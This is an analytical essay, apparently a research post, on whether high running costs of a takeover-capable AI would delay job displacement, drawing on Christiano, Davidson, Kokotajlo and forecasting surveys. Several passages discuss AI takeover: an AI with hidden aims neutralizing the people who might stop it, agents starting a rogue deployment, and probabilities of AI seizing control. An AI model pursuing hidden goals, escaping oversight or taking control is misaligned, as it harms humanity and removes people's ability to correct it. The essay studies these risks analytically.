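In the $1 case, running ten instances for a year costs less than employing one average American worker. If people still had their jobs when such an AI attempted a takeover, price would not be the reason. In the other two cases, price would delay the replacement of workers, and for longer if prices fell more slowly.

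An attempt also has to finish before employers can afford the AI. A 180-day plan would finish in time in either of the more expensive cases, but a three-year plan would finish too late even if the AI had initially cost $40,000 an hour.

In the $40,000 case, price adds the full 2.9 years only if companies can't start reorganizing until the AI is affordable. If reorganizing takes about three years and they can do all of it while they wait, price adds almost nothing.

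Companies keep building chips while the price of AI falls, which limits how much a chip shortage could add to the wait. Suppose a $1 instance uses as much computation as a current frontier agent, and a $1,000 instance uses 1,000 times as much. The world's new chips, which could run 30 million to 170 million current agents, could run only 30,000 to 170,000 of the $1,000 instances. Over the next 1.3 years, capacity would grow about sevenfold at its recent pace. Each instance would also need about 13 times less computation, and cheaper hardware would account for the rest of the fall in price. The chips could then run 3 million to 16 million instances, but matching the hours of American knowledge workers would take 24 million. Competition for chips might keep the price above $50 for up to seven months longer. In the $40,000 case, the longer wait gives companies time to build nearly enough chips.

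This assumes the chips do ordinary work. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discuss a shift of computing power from serving customers to training new models. They expect Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid other users for most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. If the companies used it mainly to improve their own AI, AI could be late to displace workers even at $1 an hour.

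### Weaker AI that employers can already afford

The table leaves out everything before the first takeover-capable AI. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that it is easier to build a worse version of something, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before any AI is powerful enough to take it over. He expressed this as a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

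Christiano thought this pattern had held very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knew was that chimpanzees have only slightly worse brains than humans, yet those brains are almost useless for building a civilization. He considered the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI useful.

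His argument is a serious problem for the argument from price. By the time the best AI costs $40,000 an hour, its predecessors have become much cheaper, and employers can use those instead. How much this matters depends on how far behind the predecessors are.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how quickly AI could go from doing 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to doing all of it. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computation used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. Effective compute grows as investors spend more and AI speeds up research, while slow experiments and chip production limit its growth. If it grows about 22-fold a year, it increases 10,000-fold in three years. Davidson gave a 25% chance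 that the rise from 20% to 100% would take less than one year, about a 50% chance that it would take less than three, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

The model is about what AI could do, and Davidson expected employers to take longer to use it. He thought that if AI did what people wanted, it might take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%.

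The next table combines Davidson's three years with the waits in the first table. It shows the best AI that employers could afford on the day an AI able to do everything first appears, if AI's share of cognitive work rises in a straight line, every new model opens at the same price, and prices fall tenfold a year.

| Opening price per hour | Age of the best affordable AI | Share of cognitive work it could do, if the rise takes three years | The same, if the rise takes ten years |
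|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | New | 100% | 100% |
| $1,000 | 1.3 years | 65% | 90% |
| $40,000 | 2.9 years | 23% | 77% |

If the rise takes ten years, Christiano's objection is strong at every price, because employers can already afford AI that does most cognitive work. If it takes three, the result depends heavily on price. AI able to do 20% of cognitive work would have been affordable for three years in the $1 case, for 20 months in the $1,000 case, and for only about five weeks in the $40,000 case, which is too little time for most companies to reorganize.

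Assuming a constant opening price favors the argument from price. If opening prices rise threefold a year, as the lowest estimate for the best benchmark scores suggests, older models started out cheaper. The best affordable AI in the $40,000 case would then be two years old and able to do about 48% of cognitive work. An AI might also be capable of a takeover before it could do all cognitive work. If it became capable of one when it could do 60%, halfway through a three-year rise, employers in the $1,000 case could afford AI that did about 25%.

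### How displacement could still come late

Economic effects can lag behind what AI can do. In one scenario described by Kokotajlo, which doesn't require AI to be expensive, a new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. An AI with hidden aims of its own needs less time, because it only has to neutralize the people who might stop it. When the point of no return comes, weaker AI is already very profitable and many people are alarmed about the risk, but the robots and other products that would speed up growth are not yet in wide use.

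Kokotajlo also describes a research "sonic boom", in which by the time one generation of AI affects the economy, developers have built several better ones. He thinks the stock market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output. Share prices can rise as soon as investors expect profits, even before employers replace any workers.

The rise can also be gradual but short. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point about economic data: if AI's output starts small and grows much faster than the rest of the economy, it may have no major effect on the total until shortly before it dominates. A reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the totals are:

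| Years from the point where AI matches human output | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| −2 | 11 | 111 |
| −1 | 33 | 133 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| +1 | 300 | 400 |

Total output first doubles within a year when it goes from 200 to 400. It almost doubled over the previous four years, so a little growth in human output would be enough to meet Christiano's condition. Yet two years before AI output matched human output, AI had added only 11% to what people produced. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would start at a total of 150, and output would have grown by only half in the four years before. Christiano's prediction would then be wrong, even though AI had improved smoothly.

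According to the reply, real growth is likely to be more gradual than this, mainly because people and AI often produce more together than separately, but also because building chips and running experiments take time. Even so, its author had raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with most of the increase in borderline cases. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's earlier figure as about one in three. The two sides therefore disagree less than their labels suggest.

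Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reached $3 trillion a year, though he called the number especially unreliable. He didn't go higher because he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, and $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6%. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $40 billion in October 2026 was a little over 1% of $3 trillion.

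Current disagreements are mostly about how long the rise will take. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discuss whether AI could improve itself extremely quickly on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to have fully automated AI research in 2027. If he is right, even an AI that becomes affordable within a year could by then be far behind the best one.

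### What each side has to assume about price

Christiano's objection depends on employers being able to afford AI almost as good as the best. They can if new AI first sells for about a worker's wage or less, or if prices fall quickly relative to how fast AI improves. The condition also holds if much weaker AI is worth almost as much to employers, as Christiano argued in 2018.

The argument from price requires that the first takeover-capable AI cost hundreds of times a worker's wage, and that its affordable predecessors be too weak, or too new, to have replaced many workers. The AI must also be able to succeed with few instances, because hardly anyone could pay for thousands of them at $40,000 an hour each.

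People who expect a very fast rise don't need to assume anything about price. Davidson's model tends to imply cheap AI. In one example that uses his figures, a tenth of the chips that trained a human-level AI could then run about 100 million copies of it. That AI fits the $1 case, but it could still attempt a takeover before most companies had reorganized to use it.

A high price matters most when progress is fast but not extremely fast. If AI takes ten years to go from 20% of cognitive work to all of it, a wait of 2.9 years leaves plenty of time for job losses beforehand. If it takes a few months, displacement will probably be late whatever the price. In between, a price of $40,000 could mean that employers have had useful AI for weeks rather than years.

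### Price in the wording of forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI seem to offer another way to compare the two dates, but some include a price and others don't.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An AI that did every task better than humans but cost $1,000 an hour would not meet this definition. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the answers are not forecasts of job losses. For individual tasks, such as building a payment website, they set no limit on cost and asked only when one of the best-funded AI companies could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to.

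The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a looser price limit. Its panel forecast when a commercially available AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. For work that costs $50 an hour, the limit is $250. An AI first sold for $1,000 an hour would reach that limit after 0.6 years, and one first sold for $40,000 an hour would reach it after 2.2 years. An AI that its developer never sold would not count, however little it cost to run.

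Other forecasts concern ability alone. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task is 2030.

| Milestone | Price condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | Cheaper than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | 50% chance by 2116 |
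| AI outperforms top professionals at nonphysical work | At most five times the cost of human labor | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| AI is better than people at every cognitive task | None | Median of 2030 |
| AI takeover | None | About a 50% chance by November 2029 if development continues as fast as possible |

The 2030 and 2047 forecasts came from different groups answering different questions, so the 17 years between them can't be read as the time AI will take to become cheap. The forecasters who gave 2030 were mostly junior AI professionals, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and their milestone covered only cognitive tasks. Wording can also shift forecasts by much more than any plausible delay from price. Grace and colleagues got answers about 70 years apart for "every task" and "every occupation",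 though both definitions required machines to be cheaper than human workers, and they could not explain the gap. For the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

A price condition can still change a forecast greatly. A 2023 entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy put the chance of AI doing most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at under 1%. Even assuming developers had invented the necessary algorithms and a way for AI to learn quickly, it put the chance of the price falling that low at only 16%. The estimate excluded superhuman AI costing more than that, so someone could accept it in full and still expect a takeover before 2043.

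The last row of the table comes from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano opened by saying there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. The roughly even odds apply if development continues as fast as possible, and he hopes governments will slow it down.

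This looks very different from medians of 2050 and 2047, but price explains little of the difference. Removing the institute's price limit would make its dates at most about two years earlier, even if the AI initially cost $40,000 an hour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the 2050 median assumes this happens. Without that assumption, the median would be in the late 2050s.

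Christiano and the panel also answered different questions. He gave the risk of an event within a fixed period, while the panel gave the median date of a different event. But they still disagree, since combining the panel's median answers gives only about a 20% chance of the milestone by 2039, ten years after Christiano's three-year period ends.

The experts may have underestimated how fast AI would progress. They answered between April 20 and May 11, before most of the three to six months that Christiano found alarming. Their median forecast was that AI would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

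### Mistakes to look for

A low cost on a benchmark doesn't mean AI can do a whole job at that price. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can simply automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people have. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how AI companies instead try to build in skills before release, with practice environments for tasks such as creating financial models in Excel. Suppose a company must spend $2 million to teach an AI the work of 20 employees, who together work 40,000 hours a year. An AI that costs $1 an hour on a benchmark would cost $51 an hour in its first year, slightly more than the employees.

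Current prices can also be a poor guide to what the first takeover-capable AI will cost. It may need far more computation than current models, and computation may get more expensive. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter about AI, summarizes an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI could make computing power at least ten times more expensive in the coming years. A tenfold increase would add a year to each nonzero wait in the first table, making it 2.3 years for the $1,000 AI and 3.9 years for the $40,000 AI. The $1 AI would cost $10 and still undercut the average worker. It would also be a mistake to assume that an AI will stay at its opening price, since it could become 100 times cheaper in a year or two.

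A forecast can contain an assumption about price without mentioning price. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading developer would keep over its human software engineers if it could use only one of the two for coding. Suppose the engineers cost $1 billion a year and the AI costs $3 billion but does ten times as much useful work. The developer might well keep the AI. An employer that needed only as much work as the engineers do would pay $300 million for it, if it could buy a tenth as much of the AI's work. But if the AI cost more because its work was much better, an employer that didn't need that quality might keep its staff.

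Finally, an AI that can attempt a takeover may not be able to succeed. The yearly cost of ten instances shows who could pay for an attempt, not whether ten would be enough. METR found that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it robust, which is evidence about attempts, while Christiano's warning is about success. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and puts the risk of takeover over the same period closer to 10% than to 1%. The second figure allows for developers slowing down, and he thinks the risk would be significantly higher if they didn't. Even so, he treats building such an AI and losing control to it as separate events with separate probabilities.
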